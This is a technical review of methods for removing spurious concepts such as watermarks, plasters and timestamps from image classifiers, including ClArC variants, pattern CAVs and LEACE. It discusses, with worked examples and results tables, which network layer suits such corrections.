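The penultimate layer of ResNet-50 and most of the layers before it are candidates for removing a watermark, which scored as simple, unless the network has suppressed the concept or compressed it into the direction of a class.

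## How is a concept removed at a chosen layer?

Most methods for removing a concept inside a network split the network at some layer l. The first part turns an image into activations a, and the second part, the head, turns a into class scores. Some methods change a before it reaches the head. Others leave a unchanged and retrain the head to stop responding to the concept. Nearly all of them need a direction for the concept in layer l, and to find one they need images labelled as having or lacking the concept. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such labels rarely exist in practice.

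### Projecting the concept out

Anders and colleagues call their simplest method projective class artefact compensation (P-ClArC). It resets the amount of the concept in every image to the average amount in clean images. Let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and let z be the mean activation of clean images. The amount of the concept in an image is v · a, and the clean average is v · z. The corrected activations are

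h(a) = a − (v · a − v · z) v

or, in matrix notation, h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz, where I is the identity matrix.

Take a layer with two activations, v = (0.6, 0.8), a watermarked image with a = (2, 1), and z = (1, 0).

1. The amount of the concept in the image is v · a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.
2. The clean average is v · z = 0.6, so the excess is 1.4.
3. Subtracting 1.4 × v = (0.84, 1.12) from a gives h(a) = (1.16, −0.12).

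Suppose the first activation measures cardboard texture, which is legitimate evidence for "carton". It has fallen from 2 to 1.16, although the cardboard in the photograph hasn't changed. Entanglement causes this drop. The CAV has a component of 0.6 along the cardboard axis, so removing the watermark also lowers the cardboard activation. With a CAV of (0, 1), the result would have been (2, 0), leaving the cardboard activation unchanged.

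The projection also distorts the activations of clean images. A photograph with plenty of cardboard and no watermark might have a = (2, 0), which becomes (1.64, −0.48). The projection leaves clean images unchanged only if they all contain the same amount of v. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because every other concept would have to be at right angles to v.

The method needs no retraining. If the next operation is a weighted sum with weights w and bias b, an engineer can build the projection into it by replacing w with w − (w · v)v and b with b + (w · v)(v · z). Anders and colleagues say that the method suppresses an artefact but does not make the network unlearn it, because the head is not retrained to adapt to the change.

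They tested the projection on VGG-16 and the ImageNet class "stole", a kind of shawl often shown on a mannequin in the photographs. At an intermediate layer, they added the CAV for "mannequin head" to the activations of images from 100 classes. With each image's scores scaled so that the largest had size 1, the average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. This is a weak test, because the projection removes the same vector they had just added.

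A test on handwritten digits is more convincing because the researchers coloured the images themselves. A small network had learned to associate a colour with one digit, and the projection made the network more accurate on coloured digits of every kind. Projecting out a random direction instead made the network much less accurate.

### Training the head to ignore the concept

Augmentative class artefact compensation (A-ClArC) adds the artefact instead of removing it. If watermarks are as common in images of dogs and buses as in images of cartons, they no longer help to predict the class, so the head can't lower its training loss by relying on them. Adding an artefact is also easier than removing one, since an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath it.

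The simplest version is to paste the watermark onto the training images. To add it inside the network, Anders and colleagues change z in the projection formula to the mean activation of watermarked images. This raises the amount of v in a clean image to a level typical of watermarked ones. In their ImageNet experiments, they did this to a random half of the training images, averaged the result with the original activations, and trained for ten epochs.

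Only the layers after l change during this training, because the vectors v and z describe layer l's activations as they were when the researchers computed them. If the earlier layers also changed, a real watermark could start to move the activations in a different direction. The head would then learn to ignore a direction that no longer represented the watermark, and it could keep using the watermark.

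Anders and colleagues compared A-ClArC with ordinary retraining for the same number of epochs, so extra training cannot explain any difference between the two. When they pasted the Chinese watermark onto every test image, the network trained with A-ClArC was clearly more accurate than the one retrained ordinarily. The two networks did about equally well on unaltered images. For a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, A-ClArC made almost no difference, because that watermark had hardly affected the original network.

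Entanglement also affects A-ClArC. If v overlaps with cardboard texture, adding v to random images makes that texture less reliable as evidence, so the head will probably learn to rely on it less.

### Penalising the head's sensitivity

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, act on the gradient instead of the activations. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), retrains the head with an extra term in the loss:

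loss = classification error + λ × (∇g(a) · v)²

Here g(a) is a class score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is Kim and colleagues' sensitivity score for the concept. The layers up to l stay frozen for the same reason as in A-ClArC.

With a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.16 before multiplying by λ. If training changes the gradient to (2, −1.5), the sensitivity becomes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The head can still use the first activation as strongly as before, because the second now cancels the effect of the watermark. Projection would change the original gradient to (1.76, −1.32), the closest gradient with no sensitivity to v. Training can instead search for the head that classifies best among those with no sensitivity to v.

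The penalty can apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues put timestamps on half of the training photographs of tench. They also put timestamps on a few images from all classes and relabelled these "tench". A timestamp should not count as evidence of a tench, but related features help the network recognise a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC made the network noticeably less accurate on "digital clock" and similar classes. Penalising only the gradient of the "tench" score did not noticeably reduce accuracy on those classes.

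To correct all classes at once, the method multiplies each class score by a random +1 or −1 for each image and penalises the gradient of the total. Without the random signs, if a timestamp raised the "tench" score by 1 and lowered the "goldfish" score by 1, the total would not change and there would be no penalty.

The table gives results for VGG-16 on four datasets. In three of them, the researchers added an artefact to the training images of one class. The artefacts were extra brightness in X-rays of hands, a text message hidden in the least significant bits of photographs of skin lesions, and the timestamps. The fourth dataset contains portraits of celebrities, in which shirt collars made the network less likely to predict blonde hair. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artefact.

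| | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

P-ClArC did almost as well as RR-ClArC on brightness and timestamps without additional training, but it severely damaged the network on collars. It did even worse on skin lesions with another architecture, EfficientNet-B0, where clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC's gradient penalty caused no such failure. It was best or joint best on images with the artefact for all three architectures in the study, although it lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 percentage points. It also made training VGG-16 about 20% slower.

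A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes in the activations, while a real watermark changes them considerably and can switch ReLUs on or off. A small penalty therefore does not guarantee that the watermark has no effect on the head's output. Accuracy on images with the watermark is the better test. A very large λ is also harmful, because it stops the head from using useful features that overlap with v.

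### Correcting only some images

If most of the damage is to clean images, one remedy is to avoid applying the projection to them. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) run the network once, check a condition, and rerun the head with the projection only if the image meets it. They call this reactive ClArC. The condition can be that the network predicts a class linked to the artefact, that a linear classifier detects the artefact in the activations, or both. They also suggest checking whether the artefact influenced the prediction, or asking an expert.

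For example, a network might recognise horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the concept "hurdle" may also weaken "stripes", which the network needs to recognise zebras. If the correction applies only when the network predicts "horse", the network can still use stripes to recognise zebras.

To see how entangled an artefact can be, Bareeva and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on computer-generated birds of two classes. They put a green box in a third of the images of the first class and relabelled those images as the second. The network learned to predict the second class whenever it saw the box, and it correctly classified only 12.1% of test images with a box. P-ClArC raised this to 100%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. The activations for clean birds of the second class also had a large component along the "green box" direction, so removing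 that direction pushed them towards the first class.

Correcting only when the network predicted the second class left clean accuracy at 40.1%, because the birds that should have been left uncorrected also met this condition. Correcting only when a classifier detected the box gave an accuracy of 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with a box.

In a second experiment, ten different background objects were shortcuts for one class. To remove several artefacts together, Bareeva and colleagues put their CAVs into the columns of a matrix V and subtract everything in the subspace that the CAVs span:

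h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

Removing each extra direction raises the risk of removing something useful. Removing all ten reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, but accuracy stayed at 93.3% with both conditions in place.

The researchers also corrected networks for three artefacts that occur naturally in photographs of skin lesions: plasters, pen marks and reflections. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then on images with a reflection pasted on. The reactive version requires both conditions.

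| | Before correction | P-ClArC | Reactive ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

The reactive version avoids nearly all the harm to clean images, but for VGG-16 it loses much of P-ClArC's benefit on images with reflections. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction when it is needed. Using only the predicted class as the condition gave 47.7% on images with reflections and 78.2% on clean ones, which looks like a better compromise for that network.

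A condition cannot improve the projection itself, so an image that meets the condition still loses any useful feature that overlaps with the artefact. For VGG-16 and the green box, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on images with a box from 27.3% to 0%, and no condition raised accuracy above 27.3%.

### Finding the right direction

All these methods depend on v, and a linear classifier can give a misleading v. Its weight vector is the direction that best separates images with the concept from those without it. This may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, which is the one to remove.

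Suppose a watermark raises the first of two activations by 1 and has no effect on the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that the brightness of the photograph raises or lowers both activations equally. Three clean images and their watermarked versions could have these activations:

| | Dark | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Watermarked | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

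The first activation alone cannot identify the watermark, since a value of 1 could come from a bright clean image or a watermarked image of medium brightness. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 0 for every clean image and 1 for every watermarked one. A good classifier therefore has weights proportional to (1, −1), which is 45° away from the watermark's direction. It uses the second activation to cancel out brightness, even though the watermark never affects that activation.

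Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such a vector a filter CAV and propose a pattern CAV instead. Let t be 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others. The pattern CAV is the covariance of the activations with t, divided by the variance of t:

p = average of (a − ā)(t − t̄) / variance of t

where ā and t̄ are the means. For a yes-or-no label, this simplifies to the mean activation of images with the concept minus the mean activation of images without it. In the example, that is (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0), the correct direction.

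The scale of the activations can also distort a classifier's CAV. If we multiply one activation by 10 for every input, the concept's effect on it also grows tenfold, but an ordinary logistic-regression classifier needs only a tenth of the weight on it, so its CAV shrinks along that axis. The pattern CAV correctly grows tenfold along the same axis.

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues took the difference between activations for the same image with and without an artificial concept, which gives the true direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on three datasets, the pattern CAV was closer to this direction than the CAV from a support vector machine (SVM), the most common classifier for this purpose. The SVM was better at detecting whether the concept was present. It is therefore reasonable to use an SVM as the detector in reactive ClArC and a pattern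 CAV for the projection, as Bareeva and colleagues do.

Using better directions also made the corrections more effective. Pahde and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to networks that had learned to rely on extra brightness in X-rays or on timestamps in photographs of skin lesions. The table shows percentage accuracy when every test image has the artefact.

| | Brightness: before | SVM | Pattern | Timestamp: before | SVM | Pattern |
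|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50 | 70 | 75 | 28 | 36 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 48 | 55 | 59 | 51 | 68 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46 | 75 | 75 | 55 | 65 | 72 |
| Vision transformer | 38 | 48 | 61 | 67 | 61 | 73 |

The largest difference is for VGG-16 and timestamps, where correction with the SVM's direction barely worked. For VGG-16 and brightness, correction with the SVM's direction also reduced accuracy on clean images from 78% to 69%, while the pattern CAV left it at 78%. In the other rows, the pattern CAV's advantage is often a few points. For real plasters on skin lesions, all the directions gave nearly the same accuracy, probably because most of these networks had not relied much on the plasters.

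The pattern CAV averages out variation unrelated to the concept, such as brightness in the example, but not features that tend to accompany the concept. If the watermarked examples are all cartons and the clean ones are not, the difference between the means includes cardboard. Taking both sets from the same class helps, but is not always enough. Anders and colleagues found that some photographs of stoles had rounded corners, and all of these showed the same person in the same blue stole. No set of examples could separate the corners from the garment, and at one layer the projection mainly reduced the network's reliance on the stole.

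Bareeva and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples affects the computed direction. For plasters in EfficientNet-B0, a pattern CAV from ordinary images in the dataset had a cosine similarity of −0.08 with the true direction, no better than a random vector. When they pasted plasters onto clean images and compared the two versions, the similarity was 0.45. It is therefore better to compute the direction from such pairs when the artefact can be added to clean images.

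### Erasing a concept for all linear classifiers

Least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023), is mathematically guaranteed to prevent any linear classifier from detecting the concept in the changed activations. Of all the linear corrections that achieve this, including those that add a constant, it changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance.

It uses one direction to measure the concept and another to remove it. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

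r(a) = a − c(a) p, with c(a) = pᵀΣ⁻¹(a − ā) / (pᵀΣ⁻¹p)

where p is the pattern CAV and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. The number c(a) estimates how much of the concept the image contains relative to the average, and it corrects for other variation much as a classifier does. In the brightness example, c(a) is the first activation minus the second, minus 0.5. The table compares the results for the bright image.

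| | Clean | Watermarked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Projection along the classifier's direction | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Projection along the pattern CAV | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| LEACE | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |

Projecting along the classifier's direction leaves half of the watermark's effect on the first activation and creates an equal effect on the second. Projecting along the pattern CAV removes the watermark completely but sets the first activation to 0 in every image, so it no longer varies with brightness. LEACE also removes the watermark completely, but the first activation still rises with brightness, from −0.5 in the dark image to 1.5 in the bright one.

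*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of LEACE's guarantee. The guarantee is equivalent to images with and without the concept having the same mean activation, and it holds exactly only on the data used to compute the correction. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept, so if an engineer applies LEACE before the penultimate layer, later layers could in principle reconstruct the watermark.

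Removing a concept at the penultimate layer causes a different problem when the concept is correlated with the class. Making the mean activations equal for images with and without the concept also makes their mean class scores equal. If most watermarked images are cartons, the mean "carton" score can be the same with and without the watermark only if some of the evidence for cartons is lost. He et al. prove a version of this conflict and propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each class separately. On chest X-rays in which chest tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung, the variant recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. However, they worked with the final outputs of pretrained networks and did not correct a classifier at an inner layer.

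### What the methods assume about layer l

The basic versions of these methods represent the concept as a single direction in layer l, which may not work even for a simple artefact. In a layer that preserves position, a watermark in the left corner changes different activations from the same watermark in the right corner, and the average of the two changes may not match either very well. Projecting out several directions can help, but may also remove more unrelated information.

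They also assume that no useful feature shares the concept's direction. When one does, P-ClArC alters that feature in every image, while reactive ClArC alters it only in images that meet the condition. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC train the head not to use the shared direction, but the head can compensate by using other activations. RR-ClArC can also limit the change to one class. LEACE still works when the useful feature varies independently of the concept, as brightness does in the example, but not when the feature is a class that usually appears together with the concept.

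These assumptions can hold in one layer but not in another. For example, a watermark could have a direction that almost no other concept uses in one layer, but share a direction with cardboard in a later layer. Dreyer and colleagues corrected all their networks at the last convolutional layer because they expected concepts to be best separated there, but they acknowledge that this may not always be the best choice.

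## Does the best layer for removal depend on the concept's complexity?

The best layer may depend on the concept's complexity, but the evidence is thin. In the most direct test, Anders and colleagues tried both of their methods at different layers of VGG-16 and concluded that simple artefacts are easier to remove at early layers and complex ones at later layers. However, they tested only three layers and a handful of artefacts, and they judged complexity by eye. Their simple artefacts also appear in the same place in every photograph, which may explain the results better than simplicity does. The two main follow-up studies corrected networks only at the last convolutional layer, so they did not compare layers.

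### Finding artefacts by clustering heat maps

The researchers first had to find artefacts without knowing what to look for. They took one class at a time and followed these steps:

1. For each image, they computed a heat map of the pixels that supported the network's decision. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the class score and passes it backwards. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.
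2. They linked each map to the maps most similar to it and used the links to give every image a short list of coordinates. Images with similar maps ended up close together.
3. They divided the images into clusters and scored how well the clusters separated.
4. They looked at the most distinct clusters and decided whether the images shared an artefact.

The score compares the distances between clusters with the distances inside them. In outline,

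separation = (scatter of the cluster means around the overall mean) / (scatter of the images around their own cluster's mean)

where scatter is a sum of squared distances. Suppose one cluster has images at 0 and 2 and another has images at 10 and 12. The cluster means are 1 and 11 and the overall mean is 6, so the score is (25 + 25) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 12.5. If the second cluster were at 3 and 5, the score would be only about 1.1. The researchers averaged the score over divisions into 2 to 32 clusters.

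A high score means that the network treats some images of a class differently from the rest, but the difference may not involve an artefact. Among the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest scores, the score predicted well which ones contained artefacts. Among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-scoring ones, it did little better than chance.

### Where the clusters separate best

The backward pass can stop at any layer, so Anders and colleagues could also cluster images by the shares of units inside the network. They compared the input with several layers up to one they call layer 10, for three classes:

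- "Laptop" separated best at the input. The most distinct cluster showed the same computer-generated laptop from behind, with different pictures printed on the lid.
- "Mountain bike" also separated best at the input. Its most distinct cluster had a grey border and a watermark.
- "Swimming trunks" separated best at layer 4. One of its clusters consisted of photographs of men's upper bodies.

The researchers regard the upper bodies as far more complex than the lid or the border, and they suggest that complex artefacts separate best at later layers. But the third case is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The researchers measured each cluster's importance by leaving it out and recalculating the score. The upper bodies ranked third out of 32 clusters, behind two clusters of ordinary swimming trunks with no visible artefact. The score that peaks at layer 4 is for the class as a whole, so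 the peak may have little to do with the upper bodies.

### How late is layer 10?

Anders and colleagues call the input layer 0 and take the other layers from the convolutional part of VGG-16, but they do not explain the numbering further. If they counted only convolutions, layer 4 would be conv2_2 and layer 10 would be conv4_3, with receptive fields 14 and 92 pixels wide. However, they took their network from PyTorch, which gives each convolution, ReLU and pooling layer its own number. In PyTorch's numbering, layer 4 is the first pooling layer and layer 10 is conv3_1, with receptive fields only 6 and 24 pixels wide.

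A 92-pixel window could hold a whole mannequin head in many photographs, while a 24-pixel window would usually hold only part of one. Without knowing which window applies, the experiments cannot show whether removal starts to work once the artefact fits inside the receptive field. Whichever way the layers are counted, VGG-16 has at least three more convolutional layers after layer 10, so an artefact that was easiest to remove at layer 10 of the layers tested might have been even easier to remove at a later one.

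### Retraining at three layers

Anders and colleagues applied A-ClArC at layers 0, 4 and 10. This method adds the artefact's direction to random images and retrains the later layers. They tried it on four artefacts: a pattern of puzzle pieces in "jigsaw puzzle", the border in "mountain bike", a coloured pattern in "ocarina" and the mannequin head in "stole". For comparison, they retrained a control network in the same way without adding the direction.

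On unaltered images, the two networks were equally accurate. The researchers then added the artefact's CAV to the activations of every test image, at the layer they had used for the correction. The control network became much less accurate, and the A-ClArC network was far more accurate than the control for all four artefacts. The A-ClArC network did best when they had applied the method at the input for the jigsaw pattern and at layer 10 for the mannequin head.

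These comparisons between layers are not quite fair, because the vectors added at the input and at layer 10 are different, and one may disturb the network more than the other. The test also shows only that the network has learned to ignore the added vector, which may not represent the artefact.

Heat maps provide a separate check, because they come from photographs that really contain the artefact. In a jigsaw photograph of a panda, retraining at the input reduced the relevance of the puzzle pieces and increased that of the panda's head. After retraining at layer 10, the mannequin head lost relevance, and the lower part of the stole kept more of its relevance than in the control network. These maps support the claim that the method removed both artefacts, but not the comparison between layers, because the researchers show them only for each artefact's best layer, with one photograph per artefact.

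The coloured pattern failed this check because A-ClArC did not reduce the relevance of the whole pattern, even though the network had passed the accuracy test. Anders and colleagues suggest that the pattern varied too much between photographs, or that their examples did not define it precisely enough, so the CAV missed part of it.

A CAV can also separate images well while pointing in the wrong direction. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), CAVs trained without any examples of the target concept were only marginally worse at recognising it than ordinary CAVs. Good separation at a layer is therefore weak evidence that an engineer has found the concept there.

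### Projection at three layers

The researchers also applied P-ClArC, which projects out the artefact's direction without retraining, at layers 0, 4 and 10. After they added the mannequin-head vector, the projection at layer 4 nearly restored the scores, but this only undid their own addition.

The scores at the other layers are hard to interpret. Adding the vector usually raised the score for the artefact's own class above that of the correct class, but not for the laptop lid at layer 0 or the mannequin head at layer 10, where the complexity rule would place them. Anders and colleagues argue that the CAVs represent the artefacts more precisely at those layers. That is plausible, because a vector for the mannequin head alone should raise the score for "stole" less than a vector that also includes some of the fabric. But a vector that represented nothing in particular could also have a small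 effect.

Heat maps give the best comparison between layers. The researchers examined six artefacts at layers 4 and 10, using three photographs of each. One map shows which pixels the CAV's classifier relies on, and another shows how the projection changes each pixel's relevance to the network's decision. The table compares the results with the layers where the classes separated best.

| Artefact | Class | Same pixels in every photograph? | Class separates best at | Projection works better at |
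|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid | Laptop | Yes | Input | Layer 4 |
| Border | Mountain bike | Yes | Input | Layer 4 |
| Rounded corners | Stole | Yes | – | Layer 4 |
| Mannequin head | Stole | No | – | Layer 10 |
| Coloured pattern | Ocarina | No | – | Layer 10 |
| Upper body | Swimming trunks | No | Layer 4 | Layer 10 |

At layer 4, the classifier for the laptop lid relied on the laptop's whole outline, and the projection reduced its relevance. At layer 10, the classifier relied only on the corners of the outline, and the projection also removed parts of the picture printed on the lid. The relevance maps for the upper bodies were diffuse at layer 4, but at layer 10 the bodies lost relevance and the swimming trunks gained some.

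This is the strongest evidence for the researchers' conclusion because it does not depend on adding a vector to the test images. If chance alone decided which layer was better, all six artefacts would follow the predicted pattern only once in 64 tries. However, the researchers judged the maps by eye and knew what they expected to see. They also scaled each map by its own largest value, so a fainter patch in one map does not always have less relevance than a brighter patch in another.

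The layer where a class separates best is also a poor guide to where projection works best, since the two layers differ for the upper bodies. Anders and colleagues believe the best layer for the lid moved as well, from the input to layer 4, but their maps leave out the input, so the maps show only that layer 4 was better than layer 10.

### Two concepts in one set of photographs

The rounded corners show most clearly that the choice of layer can matter. The photographs with rounded corners all show the same blue stole, so they don't determine which of the two features a classifier learns to detect. At layer 4, the projection reduced the relevance of the corners. At layer 10, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the corners became more relevant, although the scaling of the maps may have exaggerated this increase.

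The photographs and the method were the same at both layers, so the layer must have influenced which feature the projection removed. This fits the complexity rule, since a rounded corner is simpler than a garment. An engineer who picks an unsuitable layer may therefore remove legitimate evidence and leave the artefact in place. The map of the CAV's classifier would not have revealed the problem, because it highlighted the corners at both layers.

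Dreyer and colleagues found a more general reason to distrust such maps. For three artefacts in VGG-16, CAVs computed in different ways produced similar maps that all highlighted the artefact. But the pattern CAVs had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change the artefact caused in the activations, while the CAVs from linear classifiers and similar methods stayed below 0.6. Anders and colleagues used linear classifiers throughout, so some of the differences they saw between layers may reflect how far the classifier's direction was from the true one at each layer.

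### Plasters and shirt collars

Anders and colleagues repeated the projection experiment on two smaller tasks, again with VGG-16 and layers 0, 4 and 10. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured plasters appear only next to moles, which are harmless. At layer 10, adding the plaster vector lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised the probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. We would expect this if the vector represented plasters.

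Adding the vector at the input lowered the probability of "mole" to 0.00, so the vector cannot have represented something the network treats as evidence for moles. The projection still seemed to work, because it raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. Therefore, if a method undoes the addition of a vector, that is not evidence that it has removed an artefact.

The heat maps for real plasters again supported using layer 10. At layer 4, the CAV's classifier relied partly on the mole, and the projection sometimes made the mole less relevant. At layer 10, the projection made the plaster less relevant and the mole more relevant.

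The other task was to label faces as male or female. The network had learned to associate shirt collars with "male". At the input, adding the collar vector lowered the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.32, so this vector was also misleading. At layer 10, adding the vector raised the probability to 0.94, but the projection then lowered it to 0.40, well below the original value. The layer 10 vector probably included other features that often appear with collars in the photographs of men, such as uncovered ears.

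This experiment also tested the projection on unaltered photographs. The table shows the percentage of the network's errors that the projection corrected and the percentage of the network's correct answers that it made wrong.

| | Men: errors corrected | Men: correct answers lost | Women: errors corrected | Women: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 15.7 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Layer 4 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
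| Layer 10 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Overall accuracy fell because the network started at 94% accuracy, where losing even a small percentage of correct answers can outweigh correcting a larger percentage of errors. The projection at the input changed the most predictions, even though its vector did not represent collars. The researchers suspect that a change near the output has less effect because fewer layers pass it on. The number of changed predictions is therefore no better than the scores for identifying the right layer.

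The correction was also unreliable for women at layer 10. The CAV came only from photographs of men, and its classifier wrongly labeled the shape of one woman's long hair as a collar.

### Complexity or position?

Anders and colleagues call the lid and the border simple because a fixed change to the pixels can reproduce them. Any artefact that meets this standard has a good direction at the input almost by definition, so we would expect the two classes to separate best there, as they did. The lid is complex in other senses, because it covers a large area and recognising a laptop from behind in an arbitrary photograph would take many computing steps. It is easy to represent at the input only because the same laptop appears in the same place each time.

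A small example shows why position matters. Suppose a layer has one channel and four positions, and a plaster raises the activation at its position from 0 to 1. The plaster is at the first position in half of the photographs that contain one, and at the third position in the other half.

1. The average change is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which matches neither kind of photograph.
2. Projecting this direction out of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). Half of the plaster's effect remains, and a false signal appears at the third position.
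3. If a later layer keeps only the largest value across the four positions, every photograph with a plaster gives 1 and every other photograph gives 0. A single direction now removes the plaster completely.

VGG-16 does some of this pooling across its layers, shrinking its grid from 224×224 positions at the input to 14×14 at the last convolutional layer. An artefact that appears in different positions should therefore become easier to capture with a single direction in later layers, even if the artefact is simple.

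To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a simple artefact that moves, such as a coloured dot, and a complex one that stays still, such as the same face in the same corner. The plasters and the lid come closest. Projection worked better at layer 10 for the plasters, although a plaster is little more than a patch of bright colour, and better at layer 4 for the lid, although the lid is an object. Both results fit the explanation based on position better than the one based on complexity, but two cases cannot settle the question, and both explanations may be partly right.

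The experiments with coloured digits are less helpful because the handwritten digits sit in the middle of the picture, so a colour always changes roughly the same pixels. Anders and colleagues compared the input with the first convolutional layer of a small network. A blue digit differs from a white one only in the red and green channels, and the CAV's classifier at the input relied mostly on those two. Although colour is a simple concept and was less distinct at the convolutional layer, the projection improved accuracy more there than at the input when the researchers added the CAV to the activations.

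### What later studies add

Few later studies compare layers for removal. Dreyer and colleagues used only the last convolutional layer and call the choice of layer an open question. Their study is still informative because, in most of their experiments, they inserted the artefact into the images instead of adding a vector to the activations. When computing CAVs, they also kept only each channel's largest value across all positions, which largely avoids the problem of artefacts appearing in different places in different images.

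Extra brightness is a simple artefact, but applying the gradient penalty at this late layer made VGG-16 almost as accurate on brightened X-rays as on clean ones. This is good evidence that removing a simple concept does not always require changing an early layer. The message hidden in the least significant bits of skin photographs was harder to remove. Accuracy on images with the message improved but stayed 17 percentage points below accuracy on clean ones. An earlier layer might have worked better for such a fine-grained pattern, but nobody has shown this.

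Bareeva and colleagues also applied all their corrections after the last convolutional layer. They used an earlier layer of VGG-16 (conv2_2 in PyTorch's numbering) only to locate plasters, pen marks and reflections within the skin photographs. The study therefore does not show whether a layer that is good for locating an artefact is also good for removing it.

Their results do show that an artefact can be easy to detect at a layer where removing it is harmful. Linear classifiers at the last convolutional layer recognised the artefacts in new images with 89% to 100% accuracy. One of these artefacts was the green box in the bird pictures, and projecting it out of ResNet-18 more than halved accuracy on clean images. In EfficientNet-B0, the direction of one background object had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a class of birds. A linear classifier's accuracy does not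 measure this overlap. The complexity rule would be well justified if simple artefacts overlap less with the classes in early layers, but testing this would require applying the same correction at several layers.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, the same research group (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the influence of artefacts in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using four medical datasets. Some of the artefacts they discuss, such as plasters and rulers, have a clear location, while others, such as a slight colour shift caused by a scanner, affect the whole image. They point out that the colours of a skin lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. Colour is a simple concept, but this overlap could make it hard to remove safely at any layer. They also mention the common assumption that individual units match human concepts best near the output,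 which helps to explain why late layers are the usual choice.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tried to remove simple artefacts at a network's penultimate layer, with little success. It switched off 40 of the layer's 512 units, which responded to red skin, plasters or rulers. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but adding red to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy on them by over 20%. Retraining the network on images with artefacts pasted in worked much better. The failure to remove the artefacts fits Fel and colleagues' finding that simple features are spread redundantly over the penultimate layer. But switching off units is a cruder method than projecting out a direction, so the failure may be due to the method and not the layer.

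When removing a concept at one layer damages other concepts, an engineer can sometimes reduce the damage without moving to another layer. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) keeps the layer and adjusts the CAVs so that they overlap less. The researchers trained VGG-16 on portraits with a timestamp on 40% of the blonde people and 0.5% of the others. Removing the adjusted timestamp direction made the network more robust to timestamps than removing the original one, and did less damage to other concepts. A fair comparison of layers would therefore need the best available direction at each layer, which the linear classifiers in the original experiments did not provide.

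## Does a concept have to be removed at several layers?

A concept does not always have to be removed at several layers. In some experiments, a correction that failed at the penultimate layer worked once the researchers also corrected an earlier layer, but correcting only a better-placed layer could also work. The main argument for using several layers is that a concept removed at one layer may return at a later one. Researchers have clearly observed this in a language model, but the evidence from image classifiers is weaker.

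### Penalising a concept at several layers

Most of the methods covered so far correct a network that has already learned to use the concept. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, discourage the network from encoding the concept while it trains. They use a linear classifier to compute a CAV from a separate set of example images, and they add the CAV's squared length to the loss:

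loss = classification error + γ × (‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + …)

Each v is the CAV at one of the chosen layers, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The CAVs keep their original length instead of being scaled to length 1.

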